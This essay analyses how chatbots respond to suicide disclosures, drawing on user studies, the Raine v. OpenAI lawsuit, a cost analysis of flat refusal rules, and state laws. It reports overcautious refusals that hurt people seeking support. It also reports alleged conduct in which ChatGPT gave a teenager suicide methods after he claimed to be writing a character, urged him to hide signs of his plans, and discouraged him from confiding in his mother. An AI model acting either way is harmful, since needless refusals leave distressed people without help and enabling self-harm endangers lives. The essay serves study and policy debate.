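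When a chatbot has been warm and attentive to someone for months, then responds to a mention of suicide with a stock phrase, part of the hurt comes from the developer's decision to train it to be warm. The developer could reduce that hurt by telling people early on what the chatbot will do if they talk about harming themselves. A shop's customer-service chatbot can probably refuse the same message with less damage, because nobody has confided in it before.

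Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most used Pi, made by the company Inflection. Most were enthusiastic, and some called the effect life-changing. But a majority said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and advice to see a professional, had disrupted what felt like a refuge. An 18-year-old in Britain said of being rejected after showing strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

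*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) lists "denial of service" among 19 chatbot behaviours that can cause psychological harm. One participant asked a chatbot for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when it refused without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem. The paper also describes "Jane", a composite the researchers built from several survey answers. She has a history of addiction and depression and feels unseen when a chatbot won't help her.

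Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people who had already had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot, 283 in all. About half the experiences they analysed had interfered with daily life, and some effects had lasted for weeks. Those figures cover all 19 behaviours, including harmful suggestions and manipulation, so we can't tell from them how long the effects of a refusal last. Together, these studies show quite clearly that refusals can distress people looking for support, but they don't show how often this happens.

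### Hard refusals, soft refusals and blame

One of the six users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed came to prefer hard refusals to soft ones. She managed a disability and used chatbots for companionship. Her first hard refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she could tell what was happening. She called soft refusals "camouflage" because they put stock phrases into paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and she could no longer tell which parts were a real response to her. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to people who were new to chatbots.

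This is one person's preference, but the reason for it applies more widely. If our late-night writer mentions being a burden and the chatbot replies with a suggestion about sleep, they can't know whether it missed the remark, ignored it or followed a rule. They might conclude that they hadn't put it strongly enough, or that it wasn't worth answering. With an open refusal, they at least know that a rule exists and can look for help elsewhere.

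Tang and colleagues also found that users read refusals for signs of whether they had done something wrong. The woman who preferred hard refusals liked the wording of the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This puts the fault on the app, but it may be untrue, since a developer may have decided that the app should never discuss the subject. The app could avoid blaming the user without giving a false reason by saying, "I'm not able to talk about this, and you haven't done anything wrong by bringing it up."

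Chatbots often do imply blame when they refuse. For their study of refusal wording, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model to label the replies. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and apology and the least criticism, yet about 40% of them still presented the request as wrong. Refusals about sexual and violent harm were the most blunt and the least likely to also give the person something safe and useful. The share of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026.

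The requests in this study were clearly harmful, and some deserved a blunt answer. None was a disclosure like our writer's, and the researchers didn't ask how anyone felt about the replies. The results matter for disclosures if a model mistakes one for a harmful request, because the survivor of an assault or the father with OCD might then get the bluntest kind of refusal and the least help with what to do next. Expressions of concern can also go wrong. Some models answered violent requests by suggesting that the person might have urges to hurt people. Li and colleagues consider that suggestion a judgement in itself, and to the father it would sound like confirmation that he has such urges.

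### When people think the refusal was right

Some people later come to approve of a refusal. The man who felt he was losing a friend told Tang and colleagues that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance" and that he wished he had listened sooner. He added that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Another man accepted afterwards that the refusal was only a safety precaution, but still felt that nobody could help him. Hindsight may therefore explain some of the higher long-term ratings, but probably only among people who found help.

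Professionals supported refusals for a different reason. Several didn't trust a chatbot to say the right thing to someone in crisis. One conceded that a person might take a referral to mean the chatbot had given up on them, but argued that any other reply might be misread too, and saw no safer default than sending people to a human. Even the professional who compared a bare crisis number to the chatbot "hanging up" wanted a better referral and didn't suggest removing it.

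People with experience of mental illness sometimes want limits as well. Chandra and colleagues held workshops with seven of them, who asked for empathy and clarifying questions but also wanted chatbots to disengage safely when they couldn't handle a request. One wanted filters to block all medical advice from chatbots. The researchers' survey gives some support to this view, since one participant described a chatbot that offered potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. Participants in Siddals and colleagues' study disliked clumsy safety measures but wanted better ones.

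Researchers have also documented missed crises more often than harmful refusals. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviews 27 studies of chatbots in mental health care, 21 of which reported that chatbots were poor at detecting a crisis. The reviewers cite one study for the claim that safety measures hurt people by cutting off therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Those counts partly reflect what researchers chose to look for, because it's easier to test whether a chatbot detects a crisis than to find people whom a refusal has hurt. Still, anyone who argues against refusals has to compare them with the replies a real chatbot would give instead, including the mistaken ones.

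### Do people stop talking?

Some people keep seeking support after a chatbot refuses them. Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed, told a chatbot that she was depressed, and it advised her to speak to a professional. She replied that she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot repeated its advice. She argued with it, eventually telling it that it was better than a person because it listened. A user in Tang and colleagues' study went to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her and got at least some guidance there.

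Others give up. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. One was frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. It isn't clear from the account whether that was a reasonable or a lonely end to a bad night.

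The evidence that a refusal affects what people disclose later is weaker still. A 25-year-old American told Siddals and colleagues that a chatbot had flagged one of his messages without explaining why. He now avoids such subjects with it because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". Some participants in Chandra and colleagues' study took a break from chatbots or avoided them after a discouraging reply or a refusal.

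Someone who gives up on ChatGPT after a refusal might talk to a sister instead, which most clinicians would welcome. But a 60-year-old man in Siddals and colleagues' study said that using a chatbot had made him less inhibited about opening up to people and more comfortable with the idea of a therapist. If others use chatbots as he did, a refusal could take away their practice for harder conversations with people. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to ask people some weeks after a refusal whom they had confided in since.

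Shame may lead a person to go silent after a refusal. One therapist told Tang and colleagues that a hopeless or depressed person would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". About a quarter of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' study had chosen a chatbot because they didn't want to burden another person. Our late-night writer, who already feels like a burden, could easily take a refusal as proof. Feeling like a burden may itself strengthen the wish to die, so this is the most plausible way a hurtful reply could become dangerous, though it remains a hypothesis.

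### Repair after a rupture

Therapists call a break in trust with a client a rupture, and they cause some ruptures deliberately. One professional told Tang and colleagues that when she has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often gets upset and says they won't confide in her again, because they don't want her to call the police. She can usually talk about this with the client later and win back some trust, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

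A chatbot can at least try to repair the harm of a refusal. Suppose our writer answers a bare referral with "Great, even you don't want to hear it." The chatbot could say, "I gave you a number when you'd just told me something painful. I can see why that felt like being sent away. I'd still like to hear about tonight, because I want to know if you're safe." Here the chatbot acknowledges what went wrong and returns to the question the referral skipped. It can't do this if it has to repeat the refusal or has closed the conversation. Repair is also harder if the chatbot doesn't remember the exchange the next day, and a majority of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed missed that kind of memory.

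Tang and colleagues' participants suggested other repairs. One user proposed a "listening mode", in which the chatbot would say that it was less reliable on this subject but let the person keep writing. A trainee psychologist suggested that a chatbot could give someone a list of services and later ask which ones they had called, relying on people's wish not to disappoint it. But that wish might also lead people to say they had called when they hadn't, which is the same weakness a no-suicide contract has. Nobody has yet tested any of these repairs.

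### Why people don't call

A refusal often comes with a referral, and laws such as California's now require some chatbots to make one. Losing the conversation would matter much less if most people followed the referral. Ajmani and colleagues asked their 53 participants what they did after talking to the chatbot. About 60% took a step supported by good evidence in other settings: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None contacted a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one.

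These people had chosen to use a chatbot and were mostly pleased with it. Over half had never tried a helpline, and only four described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so many may not have thought helplines were for them. There was also no comparison group, and some would have called a friend anyway. But the same reluctance appears elsewhere. Van der Burgt reports in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. About 70% have severe scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

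People also drop out after being referred elsewhere. Among suicidal callers whom American crisis lines had referred to a mental health service, only 35% had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later, according to *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014).

Some people don't call a crisis line because they fear the police. A user told Tang and colleagues that calling 988, the American suicide and crisis line, could bring officers to the door for a welfare check. She had called before and felt that the line had invaded her privacy by checking her location. Crisis lines can send emergency services without the caller's consent when they believe someone is in imminent danger. This is rare, but a person who has had a bad experience with the police may not want to risk it.

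Other reasons have nothing to do with the helpline. Some people just want to talk. Some don't think they are in danger, and they may be right. A man over 66 felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew he could call one. A referral is most useful to someone who doesn't know where to find help or needs encouragement to ask for it. Many people who complain about referrals already know the number but don't call for reasons the referral doesn't address.

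### A trial of a short exchange about calling

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, describes a 2017 test of whether a simple bot could change people's minds. The test ran on Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Classifiers, with human moderators for uncertain cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis.

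All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. In one version, the bot went on to ask how likely they were to use it. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The bot asked the rest what was putting them off and let them choose from a menu:

- 53.1% just wanted to chat.
- 42.5% didn't want the police called.
- 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense.
- 19.7% didn't trust professionals.
- 13.7% didn't have a phone.

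Each choice led to a few sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misunderstanding. People who feared the police, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency help in fewer than 1% of cases. Some hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

| | List and short exchange | List only |
|---|---|---|
| People in apparent crisis | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up question | 325 | 327 |
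| Said they had used a service, among those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Said they had used a service, among everyone in apparent crisis | 20.5% | 16.1% |

Among those who answered, the exchange led about one more person in 11 to use a service. If we assume that none of the others used one, the figure falls to one in 23. That is a useful gain for a few lines of text. The exchange also addressed people's reasons for refusing help, which a bare referral doesn't do.

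The trial has several weaknesses: it relied on self-reports, nearly 59% of participants didn't answer the follow-up, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. It's also unclear which part of the exchange worked. People who explored more of the menu were no more likely to use a service, so being asked "would you use this?" may have mattered as much as the explanations. A later Dutch trial of a similar exchange had a weaker result. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* concludes that the exchange couldn't ensure that people used the helpline link straight away, although they said they were more likely to make contact later.

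At least 16% of the group that saw only the list said they had used a crisis service within hours, whereas none of Ajmani and colleagues' participants had. The Koko users may have been in more immediate trouble, or readier to say yes to a question from the app. Either way, a bare referral seems to help a minority of people, and a short conversation can make that minority somewhat larger.

Ajmani and colleagues propose going further than Koko did, with "bridge conversations" in which a chatbot helps someone choose a person to contact, work out what to say and deal with whatever is holding them back. For our late-night writer, that might mean drafting a text to a cousin. A professional in Tang and colleagues' study suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use, to give them a choice. Ajmani and colleagues warn that a bridge conversation may be unsuitable when someone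 needs emergency help. No trial has yet compared bridge conversations with a referral alone.

### A study that could measure safety

The Koko trial measured whether people used a service, which is more closely related to safety than how they felt about the bot. But it didn't measure suicidal thoughts, injuries or deaths, and both groups received the referral, so it can't show whether a refusal harms people or protects them. Other research adds little. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of services that people can use without an appointment or a diagnosis, found 24 studies, only three of which tested messages to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk.

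A better trial would randomly assign one of two replies to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts to a general chatbot. One group would get a refusal with a crisis number. The other would get the same number, but the chatbot would keep talking with them, ask about their safety and explore what might stop them from calling. The chatbot would withhold instructions for self-harm from both groups, and anyone in immediate danger would leave the trial and get human help. Developers already use both kinds of reply, so the trial would not expose anyone to a new one.

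The trial would have to be large because suicide attempts are uncommon even among people who think about suicide. Suppose that 2% of the refusal group attempted suicide within six months and that conversation reduced this by a quarter, to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 10,800 people in each group. If only 41% answered the follow-up, as on Koko, they would have to start with about 26,000 in each. That many people would be hard for a university to recruit, but not for a company with as many users as OpenAI.

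Researchers would also need participants' consent to check hospital and death records, since the people who are harmed most are the least likely to answer a survey. Koko couldn't have done this because its users were anonymous and had agreed to research only by accepting the app's terms. Asking for consent in the middle of a crisis would be wrong, so a developer might invite users to join while they are well. Those who volunteered might differ from those who didn't, but randomly assigning the volunteers to groups would still allow a fair comparison between those groups.

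If people in the refusal group mentioned suicide to the chatbot less often over the following months, they could equally have recovered or learned not to mention it, though a developer might assume they had recovered. Researchers could find out which only through a separate interview by someone with no connection to the chatbot.

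## The argument for a flat rule

No trial has shown whether a chatbot protects people or harms them when it refuses to talk about suicide. People who favour a flat rule, meaning a blanket restriction on the whole subject, therefore argue from what could go wrong without one. Their case is strongest as five premises:

1. A chatbot cannot tell who is in danger.
2. Its safeguards weaken over long conversations.
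3. A wrong answer may kill someone, while a wrong refusal only frustrates them.
4. Outsiders can check whether a company follows a simple rule.
5. Someone who keeps talking to a chatbot may never talk to a person who could help.

If all five are true, a chatbot should decline the subject and refer everyone elsewhere, even though most of the people it turns away would have been safe.

### Raine v. OpenAI

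The most cited case for this argument is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers, Jay Edelson and colleagues, expanded the claims in October in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025). The complaint presents one side's allegations and that side's selection of Adam's chats.

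The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon told it about his anxiety. In December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. From January, they allege, ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. It later offered to help him write a letter to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden. OpenAI's systems never stopped any of these conversations.

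In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed what it called his misuse of ChatGPT, including his efforts to get around its safeguards. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that his parents' lawyers had quoted his chats out of context. The complaint supports parts of this account. It quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and describes ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting that he reach out for help and then carrying on with the conversation. If OpenAI's count is right, even repeated referrals can achieve little when nothing else in the conversation changes.

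In December 2026, families' lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths were still before a San Francisco court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### OpenAI's instructions from 2022 to 2025

The Raines argue that ChatGPT once had a flat rule and that OpenAI removed it to keep people talking. OpenAI has published enough of its instructions for outsiders to check this claim, and the documents support only part of it.

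| Document | Published wording | The Raines' account |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Do not "change or quit the conversation", do not encourage or enable self-harm, and refuse requests for methods | OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep people talking |
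| Model Spec, February 2025 | "Never" change or quit the conversation, with the same ban on enabling self-harm and the same refusal of methods | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care |

The 2022 guidelines gave "I can't answer that" as a suitable refusal when someone requested inappropriate content. A request for a story that glamorises suicide would clearly qualify. Our late-night writer's message would not, because the writer hasn't asked for any content. Still, a cautious trainer might have stretched "depicts" to cover a person's account of their own self-injury. The Raines' lawyers read the guideline as a ban on the whole subject, which is broader than its wording.

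The guidelines also affected ChatGPT's replies only indirectly. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that human reviewers used them to rate possible replies, and that the model then generalised from those ratings. OpenAI published only the part of the guidelines about political and controversial topics, so it may have had separate guidance about people in distress.

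It is also unclear how long the flat refusal lasted, if ChatGPT ever had one. The Raines say it stayed in place until May 2024. But Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December, and OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. OpenAI published that account on the day the Raines first sued, so it isn't neutral evidence either.

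The Raines are right that the first Model Spec, in May 2024, instructed ChatGPT to stay in the conversation. OpenAI gave "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as an example of a bad reply to someone who thought they might kill themselves. But the sentence after that instruction referred to the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the main quotation in the complaint stops just before that sentence. The lawyers mention the rule elsewhere but say OpenAI added it only after telling ChatGPT to remain "no matter what". In fact, the Spec gave the ban on enabling self-harm priority, as a rule that nobody could override, while the instruction to stay was a default.

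OpenAI also stated in the Spec that it had not yet used the document in its current form, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, came out five days later, so the document itself probably didn't change how the model behaved at launch. However, OpenAI had based parts of the Spec on guidance it was already using in training, and it didn't say which.

The Raines object to the February 2025 revision mainly because its list of disallowed content did not include self-harm. OpenAI instead covered self-harm in a section on risky situations, which the Raines describe as merely urging caution. Yet under a rule in that section, the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI gave this rule the highest level of authority, two levels above the instruction never to quit. OpenAI's example is a safe completion in which the model declines a request for methods, gives a crisis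 line and offers to keep listening.

If ChatGPT told Adam about methods, it broke OpenAI's written rules in both versions of the Spec. The Raines say it began doing so in January 2025, before the February revision, so the revision can't have started it. They point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The revision may have contributed to that increase, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any set of instructions.

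A better criticism of both Specs is that OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation without telling it what to do next. In the Specs' example reply to someone who might kill themselves, the model expresses sympathy and lists crisis lines, but doesn't ask about plans, intent or whether the person is safe tonight. A clinician stays in the conversation largely to ask those questions. The February version also barred the model from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse a request. OpenAI put this rule in a passage about illegal activity, but the Raines argue that it kept ChatGPT from finding out whether a request was really about suicide.

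### Can a chatbot tell who is in danger?

Some of the allegations suggest that ChatGPT can't reliably recognize when a user is at risk. On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and according to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation tool scored it at 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe content is. People can also disguise why they are asking. When ChatGPT resisted one of Adam's questions about methods, he allegedly replied that he was building a character, and it answered. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had suggested a writing project as a possible reason shortly before.

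But the Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Adam also told ChatGPT plainly that he had attempted suicide. By his parents' account, the software detected the danger many times and nothing useful followed, so a better response would have mattered more than better detection.

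Defenders of the flat rule can rightly reply that Adam was unusually open and that other people give no warning at all. Clinicians can't pick those people out either. As NICE's rejection of risk scores shows, they instead assess everyone and give nobody information about suicide methods. A chatbot can withhold that information without knowing anything about the user, and it can ignore claims that the request is for a novel or research paper. Uncertainty about who is in danger is therefore a good reason for a flat rule about methods, but a poor reason to stop discussing suicide, since the chatbot then has no way of reducing the uncertainty.

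### Long conversations

OpenAI conceded much of this premise in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

The Raines' lawyers also cite figures from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop, and both figures describe a model from 2024. Still, a failure rate of about one in four is far too high for this kind of request, and a developer who ran only the single-message test would have missed it.

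A flat rule doesn't obviously solve the problem, because a model learns to follow it through the same kind of training as a narrower one. If 200 messages can weaken a model's refusal to describe suicide methods, they can presumably weaken its refusal to discuss suicide at all. A separate classifier that checks every reply should be more reliable over a long conversation, but it could enforce a narrow rule just as well as a broad one.

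A better defence is that a flat rule takes effect at the first mention of suicide, when the safeguards are usually most reliable and before a long conversation about it can develop. This would work for someone who opens a new chat with the subject, but less well for someone who raises it after two hours on other things, as people often do with a confidant. The defence also depends on people stopping when they meet a refusal, and some will carry on in vaguer language that is harder for the chatbot to recognise.

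This is the strongest of the five premises for restricting more than methods. A developer whose model becomes unreliable after 100 messages shouldn't let it conduct a 300-message conversation with a suicidal teenager. But the developer could limit the length of such conversations, or bring in a person, without banning the first ten messages.

### The cost of each error

One argument for a flat rule is that a wrong answer may kill someone, while a wrong refusal only frustrates the user. The strength of this argument depends on how often each error happens. In an invented example, 10,000 conversations mention suicide, and in 100 of them the person is looking for a method.

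One company uses a filter that stops 95% of method-seeking conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of all others (its specificity). A second company has a flat rule and stops every conversation that mentions suicide.

| Out of 10,000 conversations | Filter for methods | Flat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Method-seeking, stopped | 95 | 100 |
| Method-seeking, missed | 5 | 0 |
| Other, stopped | 495 | 9,900 |
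| Other, allowed | 9,405 | 0 |

Few people are seeking a method, so they account for only 95 of the 590 conversations the filter stops (16%) and 1% of those the flat rule stops. A company that switched from the filter to the flat rule would catch five more method-seeking conversations and needlessly stop 9,405 more of the others, or 1,881 for each additional one it caught.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Let *m* be the cost of missing a method-seeking conversation and *r* the cost of a needless refusal:

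- The filter costs 5*m* + 495*r*.
- The flat rule costs 9,900*r*.
- The flat rule is better only if *m* is more than 1,881 times *r*.

Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal should choose the filter, which then does 5,495*r* of harm, compared with 9,900*r* for the flat rule. If they think a miss is 10,000 times as bad, they should choose the flat rule, because the filter's harm rises to 50,495*r*.

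A death is surely more than 1,881 times as bad as a frustrating evening, which favors the flat rule. Its advantage is smaller than that comparison suggests, though, because most missed conversations wouldn't end in a death and some people would find the same information elsewhere. Suppose one miss in 100 leads to a death that a refusal would have prevented. The filter's five misses would then cause 0.05 deaths on average. The flat rule would lose its whole advantage if one in about 188,000 of its extra refusals led to a death, perhaps because someone felt rejected and told nobody else.

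No realistic study could detect an effect that small, not even the large trial proposed in the previous section. So the word "only" in the premise has to be almost exactly right, and people's accounts of the hurt and shame of being refused are a reason to doubt it. The premise could also be wrong in the other direction. If refusals lead even a few of the 9,900 to more effective help, the flat rule saves lives among them as well as among the 100. Nobody has shown which of these is true.

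The example also leaves out people who try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, a person who reworded the question ten times would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Adam's alleged story about a character shows why a filter's score on single messages overstates how well it works. People can also get around a flat rule by avoiding the words that trigger it.

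The example also understates the case for the filter, because it counts every stop as equally harmful. A filter for methods can remove only the dangerous part of a reply, so the 495 people it wrongly flags would lose a paragraph but could go on talking, whereas the flat rule turns away 9,900 people altogether. A miss would then have to be more than 1,881 times as bad as needlessly turning someone away before the flat rule was the better choice.

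### A rule that outsiders can check

The Raines want an independent monitor to audit OpenAI every quarter, and a flat rule would make that job fairly easy. The monitor could send ChatGPT a thousand messages about suicide and count the refusals. A policy based on judgement is harder to audit, since even the clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI did not always agree.

It is also harder to talk a chatbot out of a simple rule, because a user gains nothing by inventing a purpose if no purpose counts as an exception. In its first Model Spec, OpenAI reserved fixed rules for "high-stakes situations" where the possible consequences are unacceptable, and suicide is clearly one. It added that rules are the wrong tool for many other conflicts.

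The auditor would learn how often ChatGPT refuses, but not how safe its users are. The subject also has no clear boundary. Our late-night writer never uses the word "suicide", so a rule based on that word would miss them. Basing the rule on meaning instead would require the kind of judgement that a simple rule is supposed to avoid. The 2022 guideline on self-harm was a single line, yet the Raines' lawyers read it more broadly than its wording allows.

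A rule against supplying methods would be nearly as easy to check, and a breach of it would be much more closely connected to harm. The Raines note that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have been equally firm about suicide. But ChatGPT refuses only to supply the text and will still discuss the book. A suicide policy that followed the same pattern would withhold methods and allow discussion of the rest of the subject.

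### Sophie Rottenberg and the people a chatbot displaces

Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts. According to the complaint, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. If the quotation is fair, ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his family, which is worse than taking up time he might have spent with them.

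The death of Sophie Rottenberg, at 29, raises the same worry about an adult who already had professional help. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described it in a New York Times essay in August 2025. Sophie had spent months confiding in a ChatGPT persona called Harry, which she used as a therapist. She didn't tell her human therapist about her suicidal thoughts, and she told Harry that she hadn't opened up to anyone about them and didn't plan to. Her parents found the conversations after she died.

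According to Reiley, the chatbot Harry gave her daughter Sophie much sensible advice and urged her to seek professional support. But she objects that it also made it easier for Sophie to hide how ill she was. Sophie could confide her worst thoughts to something that would never alarm her family or send her to hospital, and appear well to everyone else. A human therapist who heard the same things would have had to act on them.

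This is the best evidence for displacement because Sophie had a therapist and regular appointments at which she could have said the same thing. But it's hard to know what a refusal would have changed. She might have taken the thoughts to her therapist, or kept them to herself, as patients did long before chatbots existed. About two months before she died, she told her parents that she was suicidal, so her conversations with Harry had not kept her from telling other people. Some participants in Ajmani and colleagues' study also turned to other people after talking to a chatbot. Some people probably use a chatbot to rehearse a disclosure and others use it to avoid one, but we can't tell from a single death which group is larger.

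Reiley asked whether Harry should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could intervene. The Raines similarly ask that OpenAI tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Both proposals depend on the person telling the chatbot about those thoughts. A flat rule would discourage that, and so would tend to defeat the Raines' own request. Displacement is a strong argument for a chatbot that never discourages people from confiding in others and keeps trying to bring someone else in, but a weaker argument for one that refuses to discuss suicidal thoughts.

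### Banning methods or banning the subject

The Raines ask the court to order OpenAI to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, and to build in fixed refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get around. These demands are much narrower than a flat rule. In the invented example, they would apply mainly to the 100 people seeking methods and would not affect most of the other 9,900.

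Elsewhere in the complaint, however, the lawyers ask for conversations to end automatically for "self-harm content" in general, and they criticise OpenAI for failing to restore the ban on engaging with users about self-harm. They also cite a September 2025 open letter from a group of clinicians, who know the clinical work well and recommended something close to a flat rule. The clinicians said ChatGPT should respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs, then refer them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

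The demand that chatbots always refuse questions about methods is the easiest to accept. OpenAI's Specs already required such refusals, and therapists withhold the same information. If the allegations are true, the failure was in enforcement, and a separate filter that the model can't override would be a reasonable remedy.

Ending the conversation is harder to defend, even when only a discussion of methods triggers it. Someone who asks about methods may be in more danger than anyone else the chatbot talks to that day, and a clinician would keep talking to them. The word "discusses" also covers more than requests. It could apply to a woman describing an attempt she survived ten years ago, or a father asking how to make his home safer for his daughter. A chatbot could refuse every request for methods and still talk to all three.

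### Risk to the user and risk to the company

A flat rule may also appeal to a company because it protects the company. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Reflect well on OpenAI" among the objectives for its models, alongside helping users and benefiting humanity. The February 2025 version listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three things the company needed to do. This is a legitimate concern, since a company ruined by lawsuits can't help anyone. But the rule that best protects OpenAI may differ from the one that best protects a suicidal user.

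A family can take the transcript of a chatbot's dangerous answer to court. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the transcript ends there, and the company doesn't see what the person does next. A family would find it very difficult to prove that the refusal had contributed to a death. In the invented example, a miss could cost the company a great deal while a needless refusal costs it almost nothing, so the company might prefer a flat rule even if its users would be safer with the filter.

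The legal pressure on OpenAI is growing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against the company, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count five complaints from private plaintiffs alongside them in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The cases allege a range of wrongdoing, some of it unrelated to suicide, but a cautious lawyer who read them would probably advise the company to have ChatGPT say less.

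The Raines allege that commercial pressure pushed OpenAI the other way, and that the company dropped refusals to increase use because they interrupted conversations and weakened people's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention and says it doesn't measure success by time spent. One company could easily face both pressures, with its lawyers wanting shorter conversations about suicide, its product managers wanting longer ones, and neither group deciding based on what happens to the user afterwards.

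Most of those outcomes never reach a court. In a September 2025 interview quoted in the complaint, Sam Altman roughly estimated that 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and then died by suicide. That doesn't mean ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. But if the figure is approximately right, the lawsuits concern a tiny fraction of them. A company that learned only from lawsuits would learn a lot about dangerous answers but almost nothing about the people it had turned away.

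## What the law requires a chatbot to do

Lawsuits can make a company pay for what its chatbot has already told someone, but since 2025 American states have also begun to set out in advance what a chatbot must do when a user is in distress. They have taken three approaches. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, and part of the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) ban therapy by AI. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025) sets conditions for mental health chatbots.

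| State | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Offering the chatbot (a protocol); a user expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm (a referral) | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Operators of AI companions that simulate a lasting human relationship | The same two events | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
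| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy to the public, and licensed therapists who use AI | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Up to $10,000 per violation | 1 August 2025 |
| Nevada | AI providers, with separate rules for clinicians and schools | Claiming that an AI system can give professional mental health care, or programming one specifically to do so | Up to $15,000 per violation | 1 July 2025 |
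| Utah | Suppliers of chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | Offering such a chatbot to someone in Utah | Up to $2,500 per violation | 7 May 2025 |

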